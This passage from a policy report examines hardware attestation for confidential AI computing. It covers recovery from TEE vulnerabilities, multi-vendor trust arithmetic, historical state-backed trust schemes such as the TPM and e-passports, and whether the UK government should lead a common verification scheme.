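That reasoning is weak for confidential computing, whose threat model includes a malicious host. Such a host can reinstall the old firmware, and Shen and Qin point out that the chip's permanent boot code does nothing to prevent it. AMD designed its versioned keys to reveal a rollback, but an attacker with the stolen secret can hide it.

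A register of approved machines would not help if the attacker worked for an approved cloud company. The scheme could stop accepting Milan chips by removing that generation's root certificate. Honest operators would then have to replace their Milan servers or use them for less sensitive work.

In April 2026, researchers disclosed Fabricked, an attack that also forged AMD attestation reports without physical access, according to Tom's Hardware. The flaw was easier to repair because AMD could fix it in firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the fixes for the affected processors, and a verifier can require the new firmware version.

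### How recovery works

Google researchers found a flaw in AMD's microcode loader that an administrator could use to load malicious microcode and defeat SEV-SNP. The case shows how recovery works when an update can repair the fault. The dates and version numbers below come from AMD's security bulletin.

1. **Private report.** The researchers tell the vendor, which prepares a fix before the public learns of the flaw.
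2. **Release to server makers.** AMD released fixes for Milan on 13 December 2024 and for the next generation, Genoa, three days later. Each server maker then had to build its own BIOS update.
3. **Disclosure.** AMD published the bulletin on 3 February 2025.
4. **Installation.** Operators updated the BIOS and restarted each server.
5. **New version number.** The SEV-SNP firmware's security version became 24 on Milan and 23 on Genoa, and each updated chip derived a new signing key.
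6. **New certificate.** Verifiers needed AMD's certificate for the new key. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS* (2025) has a section on fetching certificates in advance, which avoids a delay here.
7. **New policy.** Each verifier's owner had to raise the minimum versions to 24 and 23. Until then, the verifier would still pass machines without the fix.

Raising the minimum firmware version also deals with keys that an attacker stole from the old firmware, because the verifier stops accepting reports signed with them. It doesn't help if an attacker steals a key from a fully updated machine, as in TEE.fail. Once someone discovers such a theft, the vendor or the scheme has to revoke that chip's certificate, and every verifier then has to download the new revocation list. Until then, verifiers will keep accepting reports signed with the stolen key.

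### Where recovery slows down

Some customers wait longer for a fix than others. AMD added Turin, its newest server generation, to the list of affected products two months after disclosure and planned a fix for that same month. Installation can also go wrong. Intel's *Encountered Error* describes machines that still appeared out of date after the recovery procedure, until their owners installed the latest BIOS and reset a security setting.

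A verifier's settings can cause the longest delay. Intel publishes new version data when it discloses a flaw, but only verifiers that request "early" data receive it immediately. The default is "standard" data, which Intel updates 12 months later. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, the TDX fixes disclosed on 10 February 2026 will not affect the default result until 10 February 2027. A verifier with default settings can therefore report a machine without those fixes as up to date in December 2026.

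Intel explains that immediate enforcement could deny service to a large share of a relying party's users. That is a fair reason for a grace period, but 12 months is long for a machine that protects valuable model weights. A national scheme could require "early" data for such machines and allow more time for others.

Revoking a stolen key also takes time. Sakurai notes that someone must first report the compromise to the vendor, which may not act quickly. After TEE.fail, a user called Elod posted *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform* on Intel's forum, asking which recovery methods Intel officially supported for a leaked machine key and how long they took. A British scheme should get answers to both questions from every vendor before a key is compromised.

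Resetting an Intel machine's identifier would protect verifiers that check ownership endorsements, but a verifier that checks only Intel's certificates could keep accepting the stolen key until Intel revoked it. The reset leaves the memory encryption unchanged, so someone with access to the machine could steal the new key in the same way.

The cost of recovery depends on what the attacker has compromised.

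| What is compromised | What restores trust | What an update cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's signing key | Revoking its certificate and, where possible, giving the chip a new identity | Anything the attacker has already decrypted |
| Updatable firmware | A fix, a higher version number and a new minimum | Machines whose makers no longer issue updates |
| Permanent boot code or memory encryption | Replacing the chip, or limiting who can reach it | The flaw itself |
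| A manufacturer's root key | A new root in every verifier and new certificates beneath it | Verifiers that still trust the old root |
| A shared verifier | A corrected program and, if its signing key leaked, a new key | Secrets released on the strength of false results |

Old machines eventually become unable to recover from a compromise. Intel stops assessing a product for flaws once its servicing life ends, and after the next recovery round, Intel's data no longer leads to a positive attestation result for that product. A scheme that buys hardware for many years therefore needs to know when each model's servicing life ends.

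### The arithmetic of several roots

Suppose each of the four vendors has a 5% chance of a failure that lets an attacker forge its evidence, and that the failures are independent. These assumptions are meant to show the effect of different rules and are not estimates.

A developer that accepts evidence from any of the four vendors is exposed if even one of them fails. If each vendor independently has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. The developer faces this risk even if it rents only AMD machines, because an attacker could present false evidence from another vendor. Accepting only AMD evidence would reduce the risk to 5%.

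Requiring two independent vendors to vouch for the same fact reduces the risk much further, because an attacker would have to defeat both. The chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But the service stops if either vendor becomes unusable, which has a 9.75% chance on the same assumptions.

An AI server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU does not have this protection, even though it produces two reports, because the reports cover different facts. The developer needs both reports to be reliable, so the relevant risk is the 9.75% chance that at least one is unreliable, not the 0.25% chance that both are.

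The GPU's security also depends on the processor. Gu and colleagues point out that the confidential virtual machine holds the data before it reaches the GPU and has full control over the GPU's configuration. An attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can therefore undermine the GPU's protection without breaking the GPU itself.

The vendors' failures are also correlated. TEE.fail and Battering RAM each affected both Intel and AMD because the two companies chose similar memory encryption. Shared code, or a shared circuit such as Caliptra, could put the same bug in several vendors' products. The Ritual engineer also speculates that Intel and AMD keep their chips' secret keys and that the US government could force them to disclose those keys. The post has no direct evidence for this, but AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all subject to American law.

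The table shows what happens if 2 percentage points of each vendor's 5% come from a single cause that would hit all four at once.

| What the developer accepts | Risk if failures are independent | Risk with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One named vendor | 5% | 5% |
| Any of four vendors | 18.5% | 13.5% |
| A processor and a GPU, each vouching for itself | 9.75% | 7.9% |
| Two vendors vouching for the same fact | 0.25% | 2.1% |

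The shared cause makes agreement between two vendors about eight times less reliable than in the simple calculation, but relying on two vendors is still better than relying on one.

A developer can use two vendors to check the same fact by running the same computation on AMD and Intel machines and comparing the answers. As the Ritual engineer explains, this helps to detect tampering but makes secrecy worse, since each additional machine that holds a secret is another place to steal it from. Splitting the secret between machines would help, but it would be much slower. For model weights, the developer would do better to limit the vendors it accepts and the machines that may receive the key.

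### When everyone shares the same mistake

A common scheme would also expose everyone to the same errors. In May 2025, an oversight in Intel's certification service made it require a BIOS update for the best result when a simpler microcode update should have been enough, according to Scott_R_Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*. The mistake affected the most cautious users, whose verifiers had requested early data. A similar mistake in a national verifier could stop every hospital and AI company that relies on it from releasing keys.

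Errors can also make a verifier too lenient. Intel's shared library for checking quotes could leave out some security advisories that applied to a TDX machine. Intel identified the problem in a recovery round in late 2024 and released a corrected library in late 2025. The machine's overall status remained accurate, but a policy meant to refuse machines with a particular advisory could have accepted one. Trustee has used an Intel library to check TDX quotes, so this kind of bug can affect verifiers that Intel does not run.

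A national verifier could reduce the risk by checking important evidence with two independently written programs. Both programs would check the same fact, whereas a processor and a GPU attest to different ones, so a bad report would pass only if both programs wrongly accepted it. An error in the vendor's certificates or reference values would still affect both. If the programs disagreed, the verifier could withhold the key until someone had investigated.

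A common scheme makes revocation faster. If an investigator finds a stolen chip key, the scheme can revoke it once for everyone. Without one, each organisation has to hear about the theft, understand the vendor's notice and change its own policy, and an attacker can look for the slowest organisation. Uniform revocation would also avoid having one British verifier use Intel's early data while another unknowingly waits a year.

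The scheme could revoke a single stolen key within minutes, because a mistake would stop only one machine. Before rejecting a whole processor generation, it should test the new policy against recent attestation evidence to see how many services would stop, then have a second official approve it. With those safeguards, shared revocation seems worth the risk that one error affects everyone who relies on it, particularly for smaller organisations that have nobody to follow security notices.

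### Moving to post-quantum signatures

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could compromise several vendors' keys at once. AMD and Intel sign their evidence with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve algorithm, and such a computer could calculate the private key from the public one. An attacker who obtained a manufacturer's private root key this way could create certificates for any number of chips that don't exist.

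Post-quantum signature algorithms are meant to resist this attack, but their signatures are larger. The US standard ML-DSA, published in 2024, has signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, while AMD's entire attestation report is 1,184 bytes. AMD would have to change its format to fit such a signature. That would be a good time to adopt a common format, because AMD and its customers would have to update their software anyway.

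To resist quantum attacks, the scheme would have to replace the signatures on the chip's evidence, the vendor's certificates, the reference values and the verifier's results. A verifier's operator can update its software fairly easily, but a chip is harder to change because the boot code that checks its firmware's signature is permanent. If that code accepts only an older algorithm, an attacker with a quantum computer could sign malicious firmware that the chip would run, even if AMD had moved its reports to a newer signature algorithm.

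During the transition, a chip could sign each statement with both an old and a new algorithm. Requiring both signatures would keep a verifier safe unless both algorithms failed, so it would also protect against an undiscovered weakness in the new one. If the verifier accepted either signature, it would be only as secure as the weaker algorithm.

Developers should first move the delivery of a model's key to post-quantum encryption, because an attacker could record today's encrypted delivery and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. Changing the signatures is less urgent, since an attacker cannot use a future quantum computer to pass an attestation that took place today.

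The NCSC's timetable, published in March 2025, gives British organisations until 2035 to complete their migration to post-quantum cryptography. AMD's root certificates are valid for 25 years, so a national scheme could not wait for them to expire. It would have to set its own date for rejecting signatures made with the older algorithms, and buy hardware that supports post-quantum signatures by then.

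## Earlier state-backed trust schemes and what became of them

Governments have tried several times to get one security standard into products from many companies. The US military bought computers with the Trusted Platform Module, and China restricted its market to certified domestic chips. Passport authorities agreed on a way to check one another's signatures, and the United States and its allies set up certification programmes for security products.

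### The Trusted Platform Module

Industry designed the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance to design it in 1999, and the Trusted Computing Group took over the work in 2003. IBM began selling laptops with the chip in May 2002, according to *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), a critique by the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson.

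In July 2006 the US Army was about to require a TPM chip in all its computers and had already bought Dell and Gateway laptops that contained one, according to Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006). A year later, the Department of Defense memo *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) extended the rule to the whole department. It required a TPM in every new server, desktop, laptop and handheld "where such technology is available". Anyone who bought a computer without a TPM when one was available had to justify it in writing.

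The Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) acknowledges that most new computers already came with the TPM that the mandate required, and that the department wanted the chips mainly for software that did not yet exist. So the military probably sped up the TPM's spread but did not cause it. Microsoft's decision in 2021 to require TPM 2.0 for Windows 11 affected far more buyers.

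International standardisation also came after market adoption. The Trusted Computing Group (2009) announced that ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, had published version 1.2 of its Trusted Platform Module specification as ISO/IEC 11889. Version 2.0 followed in 2015, and the group listed 23 countries that had voted for it, including China, Russia, the UK and the US.

Attestation remained uncommon even after the chips became widespread. The US National Security Agency's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (November 2024), a review of what the military could do with its TPMs, reports that the chips are common across most enterprise networks and protect login credentials and encrypted disks. But few vendors published reference values, and no finished product combined a device's identity, its signed measurements and those values to decide in real time which machines to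 admit to a network. The agency's open-source tool could report that firmware had changed, but it could not load vendors' values automatically or act on what it found.

Seventeen years after the memo, the department still required its offices only to buy the chips. A British purchasing rule that required only hardware capable of attestation could easily end the same way. To avoid that, it would also have to require the vendor to publish reference values for every release, which the NSA now advises buyers to request.

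### How far the critics of the TPM were right

Critics expected remote attestation to change who controlled a computer. In *Trusted Computing*, an essay for the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Schoen (2003) accepted that attestation could reveal a virus, but objected that it would also reveal changes the owner had made on purpose. Some banks' websites at the time required Microsoft's browser, and customers got round this by having another browser impersonate it. A signed measurement of the customer's software would expose the impersonation, so a website could enforce its choice of software.

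Anderson feared that software companies would lock documents to their own programs and that film studios would control copying. Another fear was foreign power. At a meeting in Berlin, Anderson imagined an American president with a button that turned off every PC in China, and a heckler asked about the button for Europe.

Schoen's remedy was an "owner override", which would let only a computer's owner make it issue a false attestation. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen says the Trusted Computing Group's members resisted the idea.

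Some of the predictions came true, often much later or by another route. Anderson had mentioned that the technology could make cheating at computer games harder. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) announced that *Black Ops 7* would require PC players to have a TPM and Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved software at startup. Microsoft's cloud servers would check both settings remotely from the game's launch that November. TechSpot reports that the Linux-based SteamOS does not support online games that need kernel-level anti-cheat software. Players who use Linux are shut out of these games much as Schoen feared, although attestation is only part of the reason.

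Copy protection arrived without the TPM. Garrett (2025), in *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM*, rejects the Free Software Foundation's claim that streaming services use the TPM to decrypt films, because TPMs are far too slow. The strictest services rely on the GPU, which takes some control away from viewers by decrypting the video without showing it to the operating system. Attestation has not become normal for ordinary websites either. Google proposed a version for browsers in 2023 and dropped it within months, after protests.

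On a rented AI server, an owner override would let the cloud provider, which owns the hardware, fake a passing attestation report. But the critics' objection still applies when a hospital runs a licensed model on its own servers under the developer's conditions. It would also apply to a national scheme that approved only a few operating systems, because a small company that modified its kernel could no longer obtain keys. Such a scheme would need a quick, cheap way to approve new software hashes.

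### China's Trusted Cryptography Module

China chose to have its own chip, and by 2006 Lenovo was selling computers with an early design, the Hengzhi, which still had no public specification. In 2012 the state issued standards for a Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), which does much the same job as a TPM but uses Chinese algorithms, including SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashes.

Chinese law then gave domestic chips a protected market. ICMC's *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), a conference presentation, describes a list of products certified by the national cryptography regulator. Products whose core function was encryption, including TPM chips, could be sold or used in China only if they were on the list. The rules did not allow foreign encryption products, but they did not affect software and firmware.

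Computer makers responded with separate hardware for mainland China. Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)*, a page from a server manual, explains that the built-in TPM is not supported there and that customers can fit a TCM or TPM on an adapter card instead. The Hengzhi chip also caused installation problems when Microsoft made the TPM a condition of Windows 11, because the chip did not follow the TPM specification.

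The technical gap has since narrowed. China voted for TPM 2.0, which allows national algorithms, and a later revision of a Chinese standard took its commands and data structures from ISO/IEC 11889 while adding requirements for SM2. Legal controls remain, however. Under a law in force since January 2020, companies need a licence to import the encryption products on an official list, according to Inside Privacy's *China Publishes Lists and Rules Related to Import and Export*. *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, from the American think tank CSIS, warns that officials could delay a foreign company's certification as retaliation in a trade dispute, but it describes no case in which they did this to a security chip.

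Britain could not copy the Chinese approach. A TPM can be a small separate part, which Chinese companies could make and Lenovo could put on a card, but a TEE is built into the processor. For a British version, AMD or Intel would have to change a chip they sell worldwide to serve a market much smaller than China's. The later compromise is a more useful model because it combines shared commands with national cryptography. Britain could similarly accept a common evidence format and add its own signatures to reference values and machine certificates, without changing the chips.

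### Electronic passports

The passport system is the nearest precedent for a state list of vendors' roots. Each country has its own root key, which certifies the keys of its passport producers. One of those keys signs hashes of the data on each passport's chip, including the holder's name and photograph. At a foreign border, the inspection system checks the data against the hashes, checks the signature, and follows the certificates to the issuing country's root. The system has no global root above the national ones, and no country gives its signing key to another.

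To check foreign passports, border officials need an authentic copy of every other country's root certificate. Countries can exchange these certificates through diplomatic channels, but with well over a hundred issuers, this takes a great many exchanges. A country can therefore sign and publish, with its own key, a "master list" of the foreign root certificates it has received and checked. Other countries can rely on the list or use it only to confirm the certificates they already hold. In 2007, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the passport standard, opened a shared directory for master lists, passport producers' certificates and revocation lists.

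Governments led the electronic passport scheme far more than they led the TPM, because they issue passports as well as check them, while industry supplied the chips and readers. The US encouraged adoption by requiring, from October 2006, a chip in new passports from countries whose citizens could visit without a visa. Governments were slower to start checking the chips' signatures. Many countries that issued the passports stayed out of ICAO's directory for years, and in 2018 two US senators complained that American border officers still lacked the software to verify the signatures. As with the TPM, a government had got the hardware into use long before it could check what the hardware signed.

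The passport system is good evidence that many parties can share trust anchors while each keeps its own root. A list of chip makers' roots would be much shorter than the passport list. Britain could also exchange lists with allies, so that once one country had checked a root in person, the others would not each have to check it again from the beginning.

But sharing roots is the easier part of attestation. A passport's data can stay the same for ten years, and the border system only has to check that the issuing country signed it. An attestation verifier also has to decide whether correctly signed firmware is still safe, which can change overnight. ICAO's rules require each country to issue a revocation list at least every 90 days, which would be too slow for firmware.

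Chip vendors also have less incentive to take part. Every country wants its citizens to be able to travel, so each has a reason to supply its certificates and follow the rules. AMD and NVIDIA can sell their chips elsewhere without a British signature, and the only comparable incentive Britain can offer them is its custom.

### FIPS 140 and Common Criteria

Certification programmes test a product's design before anyone relies on it. FIPS 140 is the American standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds keys. Accredited private laboratories test the modules, American and Canadian agencies jointly issue the certificates, and US federal agencies must use certified modules. Common Criteria is an international scheme for a wider range of products. A vendor states what its product protects against, and a laboratory evaluates the claim to a chosen depth.

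Government purchasing gave FIPS 140 its force. The 2007 Department of Defense memo that required TPMs also required FIPS 140-2 compliant encryption on portable devices. A team from the department, 18 federal agencies and NATO agreed on requirements, and the government awarded ten contracts less than a year after the team started. All the products used certified cryptography, and discounts for large orders reached 85%. The buyers could move quickly because enough vendors already had certificates.

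Under the same rule, the Department of Defense barred its offices in March 2008 from using BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption in Windows Vista, to protect such data because it had no FIPS 140-2 certificate. The department was therefore requiring TPMs while forbidding one of the main programs that used them. Many BlackBerry models could not meet the standard either, and the department hoped that its demand would persuade the makers to comply.

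Evaluation is also slow and expensive. American government auditors reported in 2006 that a mid-level Common Criteria evaluation could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take up to two years. Anderson complained in 2003 that the evaluation level the TPM's backers wanted for operating systems was expensive enough to exclude free software, yet lax enough for poor commercial products to pass. An attestation scheme that required an evaluation for every approved image would also exclude small British AI companies.

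Under an arrangement that began in 1998, members accept one another's Common Criteria certificates, which has saved vendors from repeating the evaluation in each country. The members narrowed the arrangement in 2014, and certificates above a fairly basic level are now recognised abroad only if the evaluation follows a profile the members have agreed on. Without a profile, two products of the same kind could hold certificates for quite different claims. Attestation results have the same weakness, so a British scheme that wanted its results accepted abroad would have to agree on the checks as well as the format. Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 and now only recognises those of other members.

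A certificate normally covers particular versions of a product, so a security fix can leave the updated product uncertified. By 2023, vendors commonly waited more than a year for a FIPS certificate. In December 2024, AMD released a fix for the microcode flaw described earlier. If a British verifier had accepted only certified firmware, and certification had taken nine months, it would have rejected machines with the fix until September 2025. For the last seven of those months, it would have kept accepting machines with a publicly known flaw.

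A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the laboratory found every serious fault. In 2017 researchers showed that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had been generating weak RSA keys since at least 2012. The faulty code was in TPMs and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, and affected products held FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certificates.

For attestation, certification is better suited to the parts that rarely change, such as permanent boot code, the circuit that protects the keys, and the vendor's procedure for signing updates. A verifier could then accept a signed security fix on the day of release, and the laboratory could examine it afterwards. This would occasionally let in a bad update, but when firmware changes several times a year, waiting for a certificate would usually be riskier.

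### No precedent for a national verifier

None of these governments ran a service that checked the state of other people's computers and signed a result for others to rely on. Border systems check data that do not change, and certification covers a product, not the particular machine that a hospital has rented. The remote checks for *Call of Duty* are closer, but a game publisher can set one policy for one program, and a mistake only keeps someone out of a match, whereas a wrong refusal by a national verifier could stop a hospital from reading scans. Because none of these is a close precedent, the case for a national verifier rests on analogy and would need a pilot to test it.

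The precedents also offer little guidance to a government that wants something suppliers do not yet sell. The American military, one of the world's largest buyers of computers, asked for a chip that was already standard on most of them. Britain would be asking a few foreign companies for new formats and years of dated security judgements, with far less money to spend. NATO and state and local governments joined the American encryption contracts of 2007. Britain could similarly increase its bargaining power by writing its attestation requirements with allied governments and putting the same clauses in all their contracts.

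## The case for and against government leadership

Chip vendors, cloud providers and standards bodies are already working on common attestation, so a government that led the work would have to add something they can't or won't supply. One argument for government leadership is that the companies that would have to build a common scheme would gain little from it financially, while many customers would each benefit a little.

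### Who would pay for a common scheme

A shared format makes it easier for a customer to replace AMD servers with Intel ones, or NVIDIA GPUs with a newcomer's. That suits a vendor trying to win customers, but a vendor that already has most of the market has more to lose.

In *Innovate privately on trusted technologies and weep*, the Google engineer deeglaze thinks companies gain little by refusing to collaborate on the low-level parts of a system, because the way a cloud starts a virtual machine does little to set it apart from its rivals. The same is probably true of the layout of an attestation report, since nobody chooses a GPU for its report format. But Intel, Google and Microsoft each run a verification service and want customers to use it, so vendors may accept a common format more readily than a common verifier.

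Customers may not fund a shared profile even if it would save them more in total than it costs. Suppose a profile would cost £10 million to write, test and implement, and would save each of 200 organisations £100,000. Together they would save £20 million, but none would spend £10 million to save £100,000, and each would prefer the others to pay.

Microsoft's Azure once let some customers supply their own virtual firmware, the code that starts a confidential virtual machine, so they didn't have to trust Microsoft's. According to the engineer deeglaze, too few customers wanted to maintain their own firmware. Deeglaze estimates that proper support would cost a cloud provider at least $20 million to build and $1 million a year to maintain, and sees too little demand to justify that.

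However, a single determined customer can sometimes be enough to make a vendor act. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reports that NVIDIA began its research on confidential GPUs because one customer asked for them. The largest AI developers also have a growing reason to want common checks. By November 2025, Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a developer that uses three clouds has to check three sets of evidence. Such a developer could pay for a solution itself, but it might settle for a private arrangement with its suppliers, which wouldn't help other users, such as hospitals.

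### National security and public purchasing

A stolen AI model can harm people who had no dealings with its developer, for example if the thief uses it to attack other companies' computers. A developer deciding how much to spend on security has little reason to count those losses, so a government has grounds to demand more protection than the market would provide.

This is a good argument for attestation but a weaker one for a common scheme. The government could require developers of dangerous models to use attested hardware and let each choose its own vendor and format. A common scheme is useful when officials need to check many kinds of machine themselves, or to withdraw trust from a compromised chip everywhere at once.

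Public purchasing gives the government a more direct way to act. In its AI Hardware Plan of June 2026, the UK government promised to set security expectations for the systems it buys. The plan includes £750 million for a supercomputer and a role for British hardware in a multi-billion-pound cloud programme.

These sums are large for Britain but small for the biggest vendors. The supercomputer's budget includes £350 million for established vendors' hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure. NVIDIA's revenue was about $216 billion in the financial year ending January 2026. Even if NVIDIA received the whole £350 million, that would be about 0.2% of one year's revenue, which is unlikely to persuade the company to redesign its attestation report.

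Britain matters far more to a new chipmaker than to an established one. On 6 December 2026 the government announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million*, 2026). Fractile had raised £165 million from investors in May, so a share of these contracts is significant for a company of its size. All three companies are still bringing their products to market, the stage at which a customer's requirements are cheapest to meet.

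### Checking chips from new companies

A common scheme would also help these companies sell to other customers. Suppose five organisations each maintain a verifier. If a chipmaker uses its own format, each verifier needs its own code to check it, and someone has to update all five when the format changes. If the chipmaker followed a shared profile, all five verifiers could read its evidence with code they already had. The chipmaker would still have to publish its keys and reference values.

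Without a shared profile, the maintainers of each verifier would support AMD, Intel and NVIDIA first, because those vendors have the most users. A hospital could then reject a new chip just because the hospital's verifier couldn't read the chip's report.

The cost to chipmakers is a serious objection. Attestation needs a protected key in every chip, boot code that measures the firmware, and a factory process for issuing certificates. A start-up trying to finish its first product might have none of these, and a strict rule could exclude the newcomers it was meant to help. Open designs such as OpenTitan reduce the cost, and buyers could keep sensitive data off a new chip until it supports attestation.

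### The danger of acting too early

Engineers from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA have already helped to write IETF drafts, and a separate government effort could duplicate that work or draw the same few experts away. But writing a draft doesn't oblige a company to adopt it, and the IETF doesn't pay for software or testing. A government could fund, at little cost, the independent implementation that the CoRIM draft still lacks.

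A legal requirement is riskier while the standards are unfinished. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, written for a US request for information on AI agents, acknowledges that the standards for tying an accelerator to its processor are incomplete and that attested TLS protocols vary widely in quality.

Suppose Britain had required every confidential AI service, from early 2025, to attest during the TLS handshake. When the relay flaw in Cocos AI became public in March 2026, the law would have required a method that researchers had shown to be vulnerable. Vendors could change their software within weeks, but amending a regulation could take much longer.

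A government rule can specify the outcome and leave the protocol to engineers. For example, it could require proof that the encrypted connection ends inside the attested machine. The drawback is that someone has to decide whether a particular protocol meets the requirement, so the government would need its own experts or have to pay for outside ones.

National rules could also divide the market. If Britain, France and Japan each wrote its own format, vendors would have three more to support, and many would ignore the smaller markets. Britain can avoid this by using international formats and limiting its own rules to policy, such as which manufacturers to accept and how quickly operators must install a fix.

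The UK government can also try to turn British work into an international standard. In January 2025 it published a code of practice for AI cyber security and said it would help develop a global standard based on the code, according to DSIT's *The Government response to the Call for Views*. ETSI, a European standards body, published a specification based on the code later that year. An attestation profile would be harder to spread this way, because a few chip vendors would have to change their products.

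### Dependence and influence

Britain's position is weak for political as well as financial reasons. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the US government had blocked testing bodies outside the country from examining frontier models, and that the AI Security Institute had only recently resumed its tests. Washington could restrict American vendors' certificates in a similar way, even if Britain led a common scheme.

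Buying jointly with allied governments would at least give Britain more bargaining power with the vendors. Arm also gives Britain some influence, since it is based in Cambridge and has begun to produce its own processor for AI agents as well as licensing designs.

Large vendors could also shape a government scheme to suit themselves. The consortium asked NIST to work with it on a standard for confidential AI. It also recommended that AI agents able to make financial transactions be required to keep their keys in certified hardware security modules or TEEs. Its members sell TEEs, so they would profit from such a rule whether or not the rule is sensible.

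Officials have to involve the vendors, because few other people understand the chips well enough. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft NIST report on confidential computing in the cloud, had two authors from NIST and one from Intel. NIST published it for comment, which gives others a chance to object. The consortium was also one of many respondents on AI agents. Wallsten and Lam (2026) count more than 80 substantive comments in *Securing AI Agent Systems*.

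Consultation alone may not be enough, because a vendor can afford to send an engineer to every meeting and a smaller user, such as a hospital, can't. A government could pay some smaller users to take part, and it could ask an independent laboratory to test the vendors' claims.

### Customer assurance and export control

The objection that attestation could be used for surveillance or remote control is harder to answer, because some supporters want it to allow some surveillance or control.

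In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple propose new hardware to verify how people use AI chips. Each chip would sit in an enclosure that detects tampering, alongside a "guarantee processor" connected to the path that carries data into and out of the chip. The processor could prove that a model had passed a safety test, how much computation went into its training, or where the chip was, without revealing the model's weights. It could also enforce rules, such as by blocking unlicensed training runs above a certain size. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the chip would erase its secrets and stop working.

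Ammann and Dalrymple want a public programme of about $30 million over three years to build a working prototype, after which industry would develop products to open specifications. They argue that no existing company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives to do this alone. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs show that vendors will build some security hardware without public money, but customers are less likely to ask for a device that can stop their own training runs.

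Members of Congress have taken up one part of the idea. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would in its original form have made location checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. It would also have required exporters to report chips that they learned had gone somewhere other than the intended destination.

A location check can use the same signed reply as ordinary attestation. A server in London sends a nonce, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 9,200 kilometres away, would take at least 92 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because a nearby chip may have a poor connection.

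Although the signature works in the same way, a hospital and an export authority need different things from it.

| | Hospital protecting its scans | State controlling exports |
|---|---|---|
| Who relies on the result | The hospital | The exporting state |
| Who might cheat | The cloud company, its staff or an outsider | The chip's owner |
| What the evidence must establish | Approved firmware and software on a protected machine | Which chip it is, where it is and perhaps what it is doing |
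| Whether the owner can refuse | Yes, and it loses that customer | No, or the control would not work |
| What happens after a failure | The hospital keeps its key | The state investigates, or the chip stops working |

Processors that are secure enough for a hospital could be useless for export control. A hospital can reduce the risk of physical attacks by choosing a cloud company with guarded buildings, but an export authority can't, because the person it suspects owns the building and may have years to work on the chip. Someone who stole a chip's key, as in TEE.fail, could answer the authority's checks from a computer near London while the chip ran in Shanghai.

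The two designs also differ in their privacy requirements. The hospital may only need to know that the machine belongs to an approved company, so the evidence can leave out the chip's permanent identity, whereas an export authority has to track each chip. If a common format made identity and location compulsory, every customer's machine would reveal both to every verifier.

The power to update the rules matters most. Ammann and Dalrymple's guarantee processor accepts signed changes to its rules to adapt to new policies. Whoever holds the signing key could change what every such chip may do, including chips in British data centres. Some people in industry already want a similar power for other reasons. Muncaster quotes an executive at the security company Okta who wants the government to consider kill switches for AI agents in a forthcoming cyber security law.

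A British scheme could answer much of the objection by keeping the functions separate. The verifier would report a machine's state only to the organisation deciding whether to send that machine a secret, and no result could disable a chip. If Parliament later wanted a power to disable chips, it would have to create it openly. The US could still require location checks in the chips that Britain imports.

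### Six ways a government could act

| Lever | How Britain could use it | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Fund independent software and mathematical analysis of protocols | Commits nobody to an unfinished standard | Vendors ignore the results |
| Pilots | Run a verifier for one public service with several vendors' chips | Reveals practical faults at low cost | A small trial hides the cost of a national service |
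| Procurement | Put evidence, updates and certificates into contracts | Gives the buyer a legal right to them | Higher prices and fewer bidders |
| Assurance levels | Define what a "confidential" service must protect against | Lets customers compare services | A label that promises too much |
| Certification | Have laboratories test the parts that rarely change | Provides an independent check | Delay and cost |
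| Law | Require companies to report compromised keys | Reaches companies that don't sell to the state | Mistakes are hard to correct |

Britain has started with research. Its Hardware Security R&D Programme has £18 million, roughly four-fifths of what Ammann and Dalrymple want for their prototype, and one of its stated aims is to bring research into commercial products. On 8 December 2026 the government announced that part of the programme's funding would pay for a Secure Hardware Lab, according to the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months* (2026). lowRISC, which maintains OpenTitan, will run the lab. The lab would be well placed to help new chipmakers add attestation, although the announcement describes its purpose only as resilience to cyber attacks.

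The January call for information was supposed to lead to pilots, but the government does not appear to have published a summary of the replies by early December. When the government announced in July that it would abolish DSIT, it assigned AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, according to a Cabinet Office fact sheet.

A law could help attestation recover faster from an attack. In October, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Ministers could include the theft of an attestation key, so that verifiers learn of it within days. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, quoted by Muncaster, warns that the effectiveness of such rules depends on which organisations they cover and how they define an incident.

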